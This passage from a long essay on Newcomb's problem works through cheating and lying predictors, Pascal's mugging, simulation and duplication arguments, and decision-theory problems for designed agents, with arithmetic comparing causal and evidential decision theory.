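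| The lie | CDT one-boxes if | EDT one-boxes if | EDT's condition at R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record, and the predictor only guesses (probability f) | Never | (1 − f)(2R − 1) > K/M | f below 99.875% |
| Box filled after the choice, for one-boxers only (c) | c > K/M | c + (1 − c)(2R − 1) > K/M | Any c |
| Box always empty (e) | Never | (1 − e)(2R − 1) > K/M | e below 99.875% |
| Box filled for predicted two-boxers instead (r) | Never | (1 − 2r)(2R − 1) > K/M | r below 49.94% |

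These conditions assume that your choice tells you nothing about whether the predictor is lying.

### Filling the box after the choice

A cheat could watch what you take and then slip the million into the box, or put it there beforehand and remove it through a trapdoor if you reach for both. One-boxing gains you $999,000 if the predictor cheats in this way and loses you $1,000 if it does not, so CDT values one-boxing over two-boxing by

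c × $999,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

A causalist should therefore one-box if c exceeds 1 in 1,000. Schmidtz and Wright's chooser, who suspected some unknown influence on the forecast, needed a probability of 1 in 800. The threshold is lower here because a cheat who watches the choice makes no mistakes.

So to take both boxes, a causalist has to be at least 99.9% sure that nobody is tampering with the box. The predictor's success makes that harder, as the philosopher Phyllis McKay argued in 2004. According to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), she thought that such extraordinary reliability should weaken your belief that your choice has no influence, and that you might come to suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating". Neal adds that she also considered backward causation, but turned to cheating as an explanation because backward causation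 raises too many new problems.

Some arithmetic supports McKay. Suppose the predictor is either honest and right 90% of the time or a cheat who is always right, and you initially put the chance of a cheat at one in a million. An honest predictor would get 100 forecasts in a row right about once in 38,000 attempts. Seeing such a run therefore raises the chance of cheating to 3.6%, which is 36 times the break-even figure. But if the predictor got ten of the hundred wrong, cheating would become less likely, because a cheat would have to make those mistakes on purpose.

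Like Neal's simulation argument, McKay's therefore gives a causalist a reason to take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect, but not much of a reason when it is right three times in four. Trickery is a far more ordinary explanation of a perfect record than a computer that can reproduce someone's thoughts, so a causalist who doubts that anyone could build such a computer may still have reason to take one box.

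The suspicion has to be stronger when less money is at stake. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) reduced the larger prize to $10,000 because he found it hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse, and with that prize c has to exceed 1 in 10. Bolton's *Newcomb's Paradox* describes a conjuring prop that stages the game with coins and lets the magician make the coins in the box disappear. The prizes are $1 and $2, so a causalist would have to think a trick more likely than not, which seems reasonable at a magic show.

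The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a version in which the chance that the predictor fills the box after you choose depends on your choice. The slides *Newcomb Paradox Again* describe a predictor that acts before you choose about half the time, and otherwise waits and puts in the million only if you take one box. A second predictor with an excellent record tells you that the first will act after you if you take both boxes, and has already acted if you take one. A causalist who expects to take both should infer that the choice will affect the contents and take only one, while a causalist who expects to take one should infer that the contents are already fixed and take both. If you trust the second predictor completely, the chance of late filling, c, equals your own probability of two-boxing, and CDT is indifferent when that probability is 1 in 1,000. Causalists who keep adjusting their expectations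 would end up 99.9% sure that they will take one box. EDT recommends one-boxing throughout.

It is not always clear whether a predictor is cheating. In a laboratory version proposed by Slezak, scalp electrodes detect brain activity that starts about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. Slezak regards this as prediction. But if the activity is part of making the decision, the decision causes the million to be there, and CDT recommends one-boxing, as it would with a cheat. Neal dismisses such a short interval as ridiculous because it leaves no time to deliberate once the box is full.

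### Empty boxes and invented records

If the box is empty whatever you do, one-boxing costs you $1,000. EDT nevertheless recommends it when you are almost certain of a swindle. Suppose you are 99.8% sure that the box is always empty, and that an honest predictor would be right 90% of the time. Then

V(one-boxing) = 0.002 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $1,800

V(two-boxing) = $1,000 + 0.002 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $1,200.

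One-boxing in effect means giving up $1,000 to raise your chance of getting $1 million from 0.02% to 0.18%. CDT recommends keeping the $1,000, and many evidentialists would probably want to keep it too.

They have two good reasons. One is that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have a lot of money. For a chooser with $10,000 in savings who values wealth by its logarithm, EDT stops recommending one-boxing when the probability of a swindle reaches about 97.4%. This attitude to money barely changed how accurate an honest predictor must be, but it matters more here because a one-boxer gives up a nearly certain $1,000 for a very small chance of a large prize.

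The other reason is that swindlers choose their victims. A swindler has little motive to run the usual game, since he gains nothing from one-boxers by leaving the opaque box empty and loses $1,000 to every two-boxer. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond 2008) describes an equivalent game in which the motive is obvious. You take the $1,000 first and will receive the opaque box whatever you do. Before opening it, you may give up the $1,000 as a bet that the million is inside. The predictor has put the million there only if it foresaw that you would bet. Hammond finds the bet tempting at odds of 1,000 to 1. It would also suit a swindler, who keeps the stake and only needs to find people willing to bet.

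If swindlers are good at finding people who will pay, your willingness to pay is evidence that you have met a swindler. In the extreme case, swindlers approach only people who will pay, so anyone who refuses can be sure the offer was honest. Refusing is then worth $101,000 at 90% accuracy. Paying is worth $900,000 times the chance that the offer is honest given that you pay, so EDT recommends refusing if more than about 89% of those who pay are being swindled.

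The break-even probability is the same whether the predictor invented its record or left the box empty, although choosers are better off with the invented record. If the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box, half of all choosers find $1 million, but no one improves their chances by leaving the $1,000 behind. A predictor might also exaggerate a real skill. EDT's advice then depends only on the average accuracy, and it is the same at 70% as at 99%.

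### Rewarding the opposite choice

A predictor that secretly puts the million in for people it expects to take both boxes gives EDT a reason to two-box. At 90% accuracy, two-boxing against such a predictor is worth $901,000 and one-boxing $100,000. Let h be the probability that the predictor follows its announced rule and r the probability that it follows the reverse rule, and suppose that otherwise the box is always empty. EDT then recommends one-boxing if

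(h − r)(2R − 1) > K/M.

Each percentage point of probability you assign to the reverse rule cancels a point you assign to the announced one. If you have no idea which rule the predictor follows, h and r are equal, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

The predictor's announcement is normally some evidence that h is larger than r. But someone who is 99.8% sure that the box is empty has only 0.2% left to divide between the two rules, and EDT stops recommending one-boxing if more than 19% of that remainder goes to the reverse rule. A chooser who trusts the predictor so little might well give the reverse rule a larger share than that.

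CDT recommends two-boxing against a reversed predictor, whether the predictor fills the box before or after the choice. If you suspect the predictor fills the box after the choice but do not know whether it rewards one-boxers or two-boxers, the c in CDT's condition becomes the probability that it fills the box late to reward one-boxers minus the probability that it does so to reward two-boxers.

### Whether any situation fits the description

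Mackie argued that Newcomb's situation "simply cannot occur". He considered how the predictor might have achieved its record. If it relies on a trapdoor or backward causation, or learns from earlier rounds of a repeated game, the choice affects what the player wins, and one-boxing is reasonable. If the predictor hypnotises people into choosing what it has forecast, or has an infallible psychological theory, the player's choice is already settled and advice is useless. If the record is due to luck, or to a theory that people can sometimes defy, the player should try to take both boxes. Once we know how the predictor works, at most one of the two standard arguments still applies.

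The step about a psychological theory is the weakest. An argument can still be useful to people even if a theory correctly forecasts what they will conclude from it, because they reach that conclusion by thinking about the argument. Neal notes that Mackie softened his view for cases where a person's character does not rigidly determine the choice.

José Luis Bermúdez, another sceptic, was not convinced that Mackie had covered every possibility, but saw little point in inventing ever stranger explanations of the predictor's powers. He challenged defenders of the problem to describe a case in full and explain how a rational chooser could have the probabilities it requires. Neal offers his statistical predictor as an answer, since it has to lie about its record only while it collects data. Its 77% accuracy is well below the unbroken record in Mackie's version, so Neal has shown that a weaker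 problem can occur, one in which EDT and CDT still recommend different choices.

*Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post, concludes that anyone who believes they face Newcomb's problem should revise that belief. It disputes the philosopher Terence Horgan's account, in which the chooser knows, without relying on evidence about which act they will choose, that the forecast will probably match it. According to the post, such knowledge would have to come from a mechanism linking the forecast to the act. If the mechanism settles the act whatever the chooser thinks, there is no decision to make, and if thinking can change the act, the chooser can't be confident of a match. But a good predictor could forecast the thinking too. Earlier choosers also studied the payoffs before deciding, so a record of correct forecasts about them is evidence that the predictor can forecast the next person who does the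 same.

Some philosophers think the causal facts may differ from the usual description even if no one has lied. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes Nozick as saying that there is no problem if the predictor sees the future. Such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than someone watching you choose, and you should take one box. Craig identifies the predictor with an all-knowing God and denies Mackie's claim that this would require backward causation. Craig thinks your choice makes a statement about the future true, and God knows all true statements, but your choice does not cause God's belief. If that is right, a strict causalist could still take both boxes, because CDT counts only causal influence.

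The philosopher Huw Price has a broader idea of what a cause is. He told the New Statesman (2025) that causes are "just means to ends", so if one-boxing is a way of getting the predictor to have put the money there, it counts as a cause. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that CDT would then agree with EDT about one-boxing. Most causalists will answer that the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is a means to the million or only a sign of it.

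### The "no-box" view

If the description of the problem is incoherent, neither choice may be right. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, call this the "no-box" reply. They say its supporters usually claim either that the description gives too little information to determine an answer or that it supports conflicting answers. Maitzen and Wilson argue instead that the description generates an endless regress, so nobody can even set the problem up. In a book published posthumously in 2004, Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard modern form, no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. He compared it to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that always climbs but leads back to its starting point.

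Descartes imagined a demon that deceives people about everything they believe. Slezak says that Newcomb's predictor thwarts people's choices as that demon thwarts their beliefs, though the predictor does not have to state anything false. To win both prizes, you must choose the opposite of what it predicts. Since it predicts whatever you choose, you must choose the opposite of whatever you choose. Slezak thinks this requirement is the source of the loop, and he compares it to the liar paradox, where "This sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true.

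In an earlier paper in *Rational Decision Theory*, Slezak (1998) isolates the loop in a simpler game. The predictor puts a million dollars in whichever of two boxes, X or Y, it expects you to leave. If you are inclined to take X, the money is probably in Y, so you should switch to Y. But the predictor will have foreseen the switch, so you should go back to X, and so on without end. Slezak believes the conflict between EDT and CDT merely hides the same contradiction in Newcomb's problem.

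In the X and Y game, you can't settle on either box without seeing a reason to change, but a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem can. Someone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable can expect to find a million dollars, and the forecast and the choice agree. The loop appears only if you are trying to win $1,001,000 by proving the predictor wrong. Causalists also avoid the loop, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor expected, and they can take both while expecting the opaque one to be empty.

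Slezak's derivation also needs a predictor that is always right, but his is right only 95% of the time. One time in twenty it mispredicts your choice, and then no contradiction follows. Even the X and Y game has a sensible solution if the predictor cannot foresee a coin toss, which is to choose by tossing a coin. At 95% accuracy, EDT values either box at $50,000, while choosing by a coin toss is worth $500,000.

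### Whether choosers can accept the stipulation

Slezak's better objection to McKay is that she "is not at liberty to re-tell the story", because the link between the choice and the box's contents is what makes it a puzzle. Neal's conditions for the standard problem also exclude cheating. A thought experiment may stipulate that nobody cheats, as a physics problem may stipulate a frictionless surface. Slezak concedes that people who met such a predictor in real life would look desperately for an explanation, so he and McKay are partly answering different questions.

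Philosophers also rely on people's intuitions about the problem, which are useful only if people can imagine believing the rules. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online studies that tested this. Participants imagined a game show with a machine that had made two million predictions without error. They could take $1,000 or refuse it, and the machine had already put $1 million in their bank account if it had predicted they would refuse. In one study, 84.8% of 99 people refused the $1,000, which corresponds to one-boxing, but in the other only 33.7% of 92 did.

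The study with fewer one-boxers added a sentence stating that the machine had collected its information before the show. Its participants also had to say what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas participants in the other study answered only about correct predictions. The paper suggests that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causation, and that thinking about the machine's possible errors weakens this habit. That is plausible, but the studies also recruited people from different websites, and each excluded about 71% of its participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Nobody can tell from these results how much each change contributed.

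Another result suggests that the two-boxers may have doubted the machine. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causalist who trusts the machine's record of two million correct predictions should hope to have refused the $1,000, because refusing it would be evidence of having won the million. But in the study where most people took the $1,000, 56 of the 61 who took it preferred to learn that they had taken it. However, they may only have wanted to approve of their own decision.

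In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky describe an experiment with a fake predictor. They had invented both the program and its success rates, yet most participants gave up 20 points to take only one box. The researchers attribute such choices to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the outcome without really believing that it can.

The break-even probabilities allow more ordinary explanations of why participants one-boxed. With 250 points in the larger prize and the success rates that participants heard, EDT recommends one-boxing unless the probability that the record is invented exceeds about 89%, so even a very suspicious evidentialist could have left the 20 points behind. CDT recommends one-boxing if the chance that the computer waits to see the choice exceeds 8%, and a causalist who was suspicious of the experimenters could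 easily have put the chance higher. The experiment shows that people will one-box for a fake predictor, but not what reasoning leads them to do so.

### When the liar can name any sum

A lying predictor never has to pay, so however sure you are that it is lying, it can promise a prize large enough that EDT still recommends leaving the $1,000. If the promised prize is a trillion dollars and an honest predictor would be right 90% of the time, EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if the chance that the offer is honest exceeds 1.25 in a billion.

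Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In the basic case, a stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward later. The name refers to Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God for the sake of an infinite reward, but the mugger needs to promise only a large finite one. CDT does not protect against the basic case, because paying the mugger would cause the reward if the promise were true. It gives limited protection if the mugger makes a Newcomb offer instead. If the offer is a trillion dollars, a causalist will still leave the $1,000 when the chance that someone fills the box after the choice is above one in a billion.

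One response is that a promise becomes less believable as the sum grows. Suppose you give an offer of $1 million a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, and halve that chance each time the sum doubles. Under EDT, at 90% accuracy, one-boxing is then worth $200 less than two-boxing for every sum, so the liar gains nothing by raising it. But this response works only if your doubts grow at least as fast as the promised sum, and it is hard to see why they always should when a liar can multiply the sum by a billion by adding nine zeros.

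Diminishing returns from money also help protect against a liar who promises larger sums. The chooser with $10,000 in savings and logarithmic utility needs a 2.6% chance that the offer is honest to leave the $1,000 for a possible million, and still needs about 0.65% for a possible trillion. But the liar could promise to save lives instead, and diminishing returns don't protect someone who values each life equally. A limit on how good any outcome can be would stop the liar completely, because no promise could then outweigh a small enough probability. The drawback is that near the limit, a chooser would see almost no difference between saving a billion people and saving a trillion, even when the offer was genuine.

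## Offers staged inside a simulation

A swindler who leaves the opaque box empty still puts a real $1,000 in the other one. Neal mentions, but sets aside, the worse possibility that anyone who can simulate your thoughts could have invented the whole game, so that there is no real chooser and nobody will ever receive any money. He accepts that someone who really met such a predictor would worry about this a great deal. But the worry affects the choice less than one might expect, because if the choice has no consequences, you have no reason to prefer either act.

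### The cases that drop out

When you see the boxes, you could be in any of four situations:

- You are the real chooser, with real boxes and real money.
- You are a copy, and the predictor will fill a real chooser's box according to what you do.
- You are simulated, and nothing follows from your choice.
- You are simulated as a test, and whoever runs the test will treat you differently depending on what you choose.

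Let r be your probability of being the real chooser and s your probability of being the predictor's copy, and leave tests out for now. As before, one-boxing loses $1,000 if you are real and gains the real chooser $1,000,000 if you are a copy who cares about that person. In the idle simulation, both acts lead to the same result, so the difference between them is zero. CDT therefore values one-boxing over two-boxing by

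s × $1,000,000 − r × $1,000,

and recommends one-boxing when s/r exceeds 1/1,000. The probability of the idle case does not appear. Suppose you are 90% sure that the game is an idle simulation and think it very unlikely that you are a predictive copy:

| Your situation | Probability | Gain from one-boxing | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chooser | 0.0998 | −$1,000 | −$99.80 |
| Predictive copy | 0.0002 | $1,000,000 | $200.00 |
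| Idle simulation | 0.9 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 1 | | $100.20 |

CDT recommends one-boxing even though you think an idle simulation is 4,500 times as likely as a predictive one. If you ruled out the idle case and kept the same ratio of s to r, the advantage of one-boxing would be $1,002. The possibility of an idle simulation reduces that advantage but doesn't change which act is better.

However, a general suspicion of being in a simulation gives a causalist no reason to one-box. If s is zero and r is 0.1, two-boxing is worth $100 more. The causalist needs some reason to think a simulated choice could fill a real box, and has to compare two probabilities that may both be tiny and hard to estimate.

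The idle case doesn't affect EDT's recommendation either, provided your choice is not evidence about which situation you are in. With the probabilities in the table and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the expected value of one-boxing under EDT is about $79,940 higher than that of two-boxing. But suppose people who stage idle games prefer to simulate one-boxers, so that your probability of being real is 1% if you one-box and 10% if you two-box. If we ignore the small chance of being a predictive copy, one-boxing is then worth $9,000 and two-boxing $10,100. EDT now recommends two-boxing because two-boxing is evidence that the money is real.

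*Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a game in which the act is much stronger evidence of this kind. If a woman presses a button marked "sim", a computer creates 1,000 copies of her, each facing what looks like the same game. She gets 1 unit of utility for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for pressing "not sim". A copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim", and nobody cares about anyone else's payoff. CDT recommends "sim" because it yields 0.1 more whether the player is the original or a copy. But if identical people all choose alike, a player who presses "sim" is almost certainly a copy, with an expected payoff of about 0.2, while one who presses "not sim" is the original and will get 0.9. An evidentialist who reasons this way will press "not sim", and the original will get 0.9 instead of 1.

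### Simulated money and unknown testers

Your choice in an idle simulation still matters if you care about anything it changes there. If your simulated life continues after the game, simulated money may pay for simulated food and rent. Taking both boxes then gets you an extra $1,000 to spend, provided the program has already fixed the opaque box's contents. In the worked example, CDT switches to recommending two-boxing if a simulated dollar is worth more than about 11 cents of real money to you. If it is worth as much as a real dollar, two-boxing is ahead by about $800.

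But a program doesn't need to fix the contents in advance. It could calculate them when you open the box, which is easier than building a trapdoor. If simulated dollars are worth as much to you as real ones, a chance of about 1 in 1,125 that the program does this and rewards one-boxers is enough to make CDT recommend one-boxing again.

Tests are harder to handle. A tester might reward one-boxing to find people who trust a reliable partner, or reward two-boxing to find people who don't fall for tricks. If the reward is worth $1,000,000 to you, the $100.20 advantage of one-boxing disappears once a tester who rewards two-boxing is just over 0.01 percentage points more likely than one who rewards one-boxing. If the two are equally likely, tests don't affect the comparison, but few people could honestly claim to have such precise opinions about unknown testers.

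The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How To Live In A Simulation* that you should decide by a weighted average over the worlds you might live in, even without specific evidence that you are simulated. The calculation above is such an average. *Is our universe a Newcomb's paradox simulation?* summarises Hanson's practical advice as living more for today, being entertaining, and keeping the famous people around you happy. This advice relies on guesses about who would run simulations and why. Such guesses may be reasonable for historical dramas, but a chooser cannot use them to work out whether an audience would find one-boxing or two-boxing more entertaining. Without a clue in the offer about what a tester wants, the weighted average is correct in principle but of little practical use.

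### Threats that work by making copies

Sometimes the person making copies announces what they want. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force says it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base, and that Dup is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. It will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

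No one can reach Dr. Evil, and he does not care what happens to Dup. But if he cannot tell whether he is Dup, he has a selfish reason to surrender. Elga concludes that he should think he is equally likely to be either one, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

The same method would work on a completely selfish chooser, whom CDT otherwise tells to take both boxes. A predictor could promise the copy a reward worth more than $1,000 for one-boxing. With 99 copies, a reward worth just over $10 for each would be enough, because the chooser has only a 1% chance of being the person who loses the real $1,000.

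By the same reasoning, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences, and arranging for their torture if they surrendered. With 300 such brains and one Dup, he would have a 300 in 302 chance of being a brain that would be tortured for surrendering, and only a 1 in 302 chance of being Dup. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions of brains. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

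Dr. Evil is also unusual in knowing that the message is true. Most people who received it would suspect a bluff, since anyone can claim to have made 10,000 copies. Suppose you give the claim a 1% chance of being true. Halfing keeps your probability of being a copy below 1%. Thirding, which gives more weight to worlds that contain more copies of you, raises it to about 99%. A thirder is therefore vulnerable to anyone who names a large enough number of copies, much as an evidentialist is to a liar who names a large enough prize.

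### Elga's principle and its critics

Elga's conclusion about Dr. Evil follows from a general principle he calls Indifference, under which similar predicaments deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. He calls two predicaments *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them cannot tell them apart by their experiences.

Elga restricts Indifference to a single possible world because he thinks it would be absurd to give equal credence to living an ordinary life and to being a deluded brain in a vat in some different world. Indifference therefore makes r and s equal if you know that the predictor runs exactly one copy of a real chooser, and makes s three times r if it runs three. It does not determine how likely it is that no real chooser exists, since a world with a real chooser and a world without one are different worlds. The 0.9 in the example therefore has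 to come from ordinary evidence about who would stage such a game. For the same reason, Indifference does not settle whether a halfer or a thirder is right about the 10,000 copies.

To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Al knows the plan, and he and the duplicate will wake with the same experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

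1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. It would still be 10% if Al learned that he was the original.
3. It would still be 10% if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Claims 2 and 3 can both be true only if "tails, and I am the original" and "tails, and I am the duplicate" are equally likely. Each then has a probability of 45%, the corresponding heads cases have 5% each, and Al is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate.

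The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a case in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. He says whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) reply that this argument is circular, because the claim is justified only for someone who already accepts Indifference.

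A variant that Elga also considers makes the difficulty easy to see. Both people wake, and five minutes later one of them falls into a coma according to the same rule. Suppose Al is 80% confident at first that he is the original. If he then stays awake, the probability of heads becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

It stays at 10% only if he started at 50%. So if someone trusts their memories a little more than Indifference allows, Elga's argument gives them no independent reason to stop.

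Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises a different objection. He distinguishes risk, where you have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where you do not. He thinks Dr. Evil faces uncertainty about who he is, and that Elga treats it like the risk in a fair coin toss. Treating the two possibilities alike requires only giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

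Weatherson also uses an analogy to explain how Al's belief about the coin could become vague when he wakes. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, gives each number on the die a probability of 1/6 until she hears that Mack has won. She then knows that he rolled the winning horse's number, so her belief about the die becomes as vague as her belief about the race. In the same way, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is the original, so his belief about the coin could become as vague as his belief about whether he is the original.

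In another of Weatherson's examples, there are infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan, each with a serial number. Indifference gives each number a probability of zero, although Morgan is certain to have one of them. This breaks a standard rule, countable additivity, under which the probabilities of the numbers should add up to one. Some mathematicians reject the rule, so the example is not a refutation, but Weatherson finds the rule more plausible than Indifference.

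These objections matter less for Newcomb's problem than for Elga's principle. If your probability of being the copy could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, s/r lies between 1/4 and 4, and CDT recommends one-boxing across that whole range. CDT fails to give an answer only if the range includes values below about 0.001. The example with infinitely many duplicates doesn't apply to a predictor that runs a few copies.

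Weatherson also discusses a theory of evidence that poses a more serious threat to the argument for one-boxing. Some philosophers hold that your evidence consists of what you know, so people with indistinguishable experiences can have different evidence. The real Dr. Evil might then know that he is on the moon, while Dup only believes it. Similarly, a real chooser might know that the boxes are real and, according to CDT, should then take both. But the copy would think it had the same knowledge and would also take both, so the real chooser would find the opaque box empty.

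### What Bostrom's argument adds

Some philosophers think we should take seriously the possibility that we are simulated, even when we aren't facing Newcomb's problem. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

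Bostrom's argument makes simulation more believable, but it does little to change the ratio of s to r. A simulation of human history does not exist to predict one person's choice between one box and two. If you have lived your whole life in such a simulation, the money in the game buys what money has always bought for you, and for this choice you count as the real chooser. A predictor inside the simulated world could run a copy of you just as one outside it could. Accepting Bostrom's argument therefore gives you no new reason to think you are the copy whose choice fills the box, unless you also think the people running the simulation are using it to make such predictions.

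Bostrom's conclusion also requires a stronger indifference principle than Elga's, since he uses the proportion of simulated people to set the probability that you are one. Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that such proportions should not guide people who have information about their own case. Someone who knows that he enjoys spaghetti westerns should not start to doubt it because few human-like beings do. Bostrom can answer that his principle applies only when you have no information about which observer you are. The two then disagree about whether ordinary experience provides such information, as Elga and his critics do about Al's memories.

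### When the chooser can simulate the predictor

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. *Example decision theory problem*, a 2011 blog post, presents it under the name "agent simulates predictor". The agent follows updateless decision theory and can run a complete simulation of the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has.

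This power costs the agent nearly a million dollars:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. It now treats the forecast as a settled fact that no longer depends on its own choice.
3. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, so the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 without simulating the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

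The agent's simulation then correctly shows that the box is empty, and the agent leaves with $1,000. A weaker agent that could not work out the forecast might have taken one box and found the million. One commenter on the post argues that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would lose the million in the same way.

An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million, but it fails here because it has calculated the forecast instead of observing it. Updateless decision theory in its original form still uses everything the agent can prove, so once the agent has proved that the box is empty, it can no longer treat one-boxing as a way of getting the million.

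In a formal version, both players are programs that search for mathematical proofs. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent looks for a proof that some act will earn $1,001,000, then for one that earns $1,000,000, and so on down. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. An agent that can search much longer than the predictor can prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing earns $1,001,000, and if it is empty, that two-boxing earns $1,000. Either way the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor can prove this in advance.

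The result changes if the agent has less time to search but stronger axioms. It cannot run the predictor's whole calculation, but it can prove that any forecast the predictor makes will be correct. It deduces that the box is full if and only if it takes one box, so it one-boxes and gets the million, doing better than an agent that can reproduce the predictor's reasoning.

Other commenters on the post call Drescher's problem ill-posed. One objects that the predictor is supposed to foresee the agent's choice, yet its forecast is supposed to stay the same whatever the agent does. But the forecast depends on how the agent reasons, and the agent's mistake is to treat the two as independent. A better objection is that the original description does not say what happens if the predictor cannot reach a conclusion. This could easily happen, since two programs that each try to simulate the other in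 full may never finish. The formal version has to add a rule for this case, such as leaving the box empty.

A causalist will say that the agent makes no mistake in choosing, because one-boxing would have earned it nothing. Even so, an agent that expected the game would do well to give up its ability to simulate the predictor before the predictor studied it. It could also keep the ability and not use it. If it quickly decides to one-box, by reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow, the predictor can foresee the choice and fill the box.

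*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) develops a general method of this kind. The agent selects a policy after only a little computation, then uses whatever it works out later only as that policy directs. When it should select the policy is an unsolved problem. If it chooses too early, its beliefs about mathematics are still chaotic and may lead to a foolish policy. If it waits too long, it may already have worked out the forecast. No single stopping time suits every predictor, because an agent can deduce a simple predictor's forecast sooner than a complicated one's. If a predictor is so simple that its forecast does not depend on the agent, the agent loses nothing by reading the forecast and taking both boxes.

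## Designing an agent that will receive such offers

An engineer who builds a program to handle Newcomb offers has a different task from a person facing the boxes. Anyone who has the program can forecast its choices by running an exact copy, or perhaps just by reading its source code. The engineer also chooses the program's policy before any offer arrives, which people can rarely do for themselves. A popular program runs in thousands of copies, so a mistake that costs one owner 25 cents may cost all the owners a great deal in total.

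Neal warns that the right choice for an AI may not be the right choice for a person, since it is unclear whether two identical runs contain one conscious being or two. With the usual payoffs, CDT recommends one-boxing in either case, unless the program cares only about what its own run receives. If one being makes both choices at once, one-boxing gains $999,000. If there are two beings, each with an even chance of being the copy, CDT puts the expected gain at $499,500.

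### The adversarial offer

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist misses a prize but never loses money, and few people would want to stage a game that gives away a million dollars. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game that a seller would have a reason to stage. A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller cannot predict.

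Whichever box the buyer takes, the seller has probably foreseen it and left that box empty. The purchase is therefore worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

and EDT recommends buying nothing. CDT holds the contents fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller forecast a purchase of the left or the right box, and p₀ the probability that she forecast no purchase. The left box then holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the right box with probability p₀ + p₁. The two figures add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. CDT values that box at

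0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and recommends buying it.

A long record of losses does not change this advice, because the buyer already accepts that the seller predicts correctly three times in four. After paying, it even agrees that its box is probably empty. A program that accepted a million of these offers would lose about $250,000.

The seller needs very little predictive skill. If her forecasts are right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still values at least one box at 5 cents or more above its price, and she makes an average of 5.5 cents per sale. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had played about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents and won 61% more often than it lost.

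They also show how the seller can turn the expected loss into a certain one. She makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer could refuse both times and lose nothing. But on Monday, CDT treats Tuesday's choice as an event to predict, not one it can control. A CDT buyer that knows it will buy a box on Tuesday expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. An evidential agent would also pay if it knew that a causal agent would be deciding on Tuesday, so a system built from parts that follow different decision rules could lose money in the same way.

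One defence of CDT in multi-stage games is that an agent who decides at different times cannot choose a whole plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent's perspective usually changes for a reason, such as the predictor completing its scan in Newcomb's problem, but nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The defence is also of little use to an engineer, whose program has lost 20 cents even if each of its decisions was rational.

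### Ways out for a causalist

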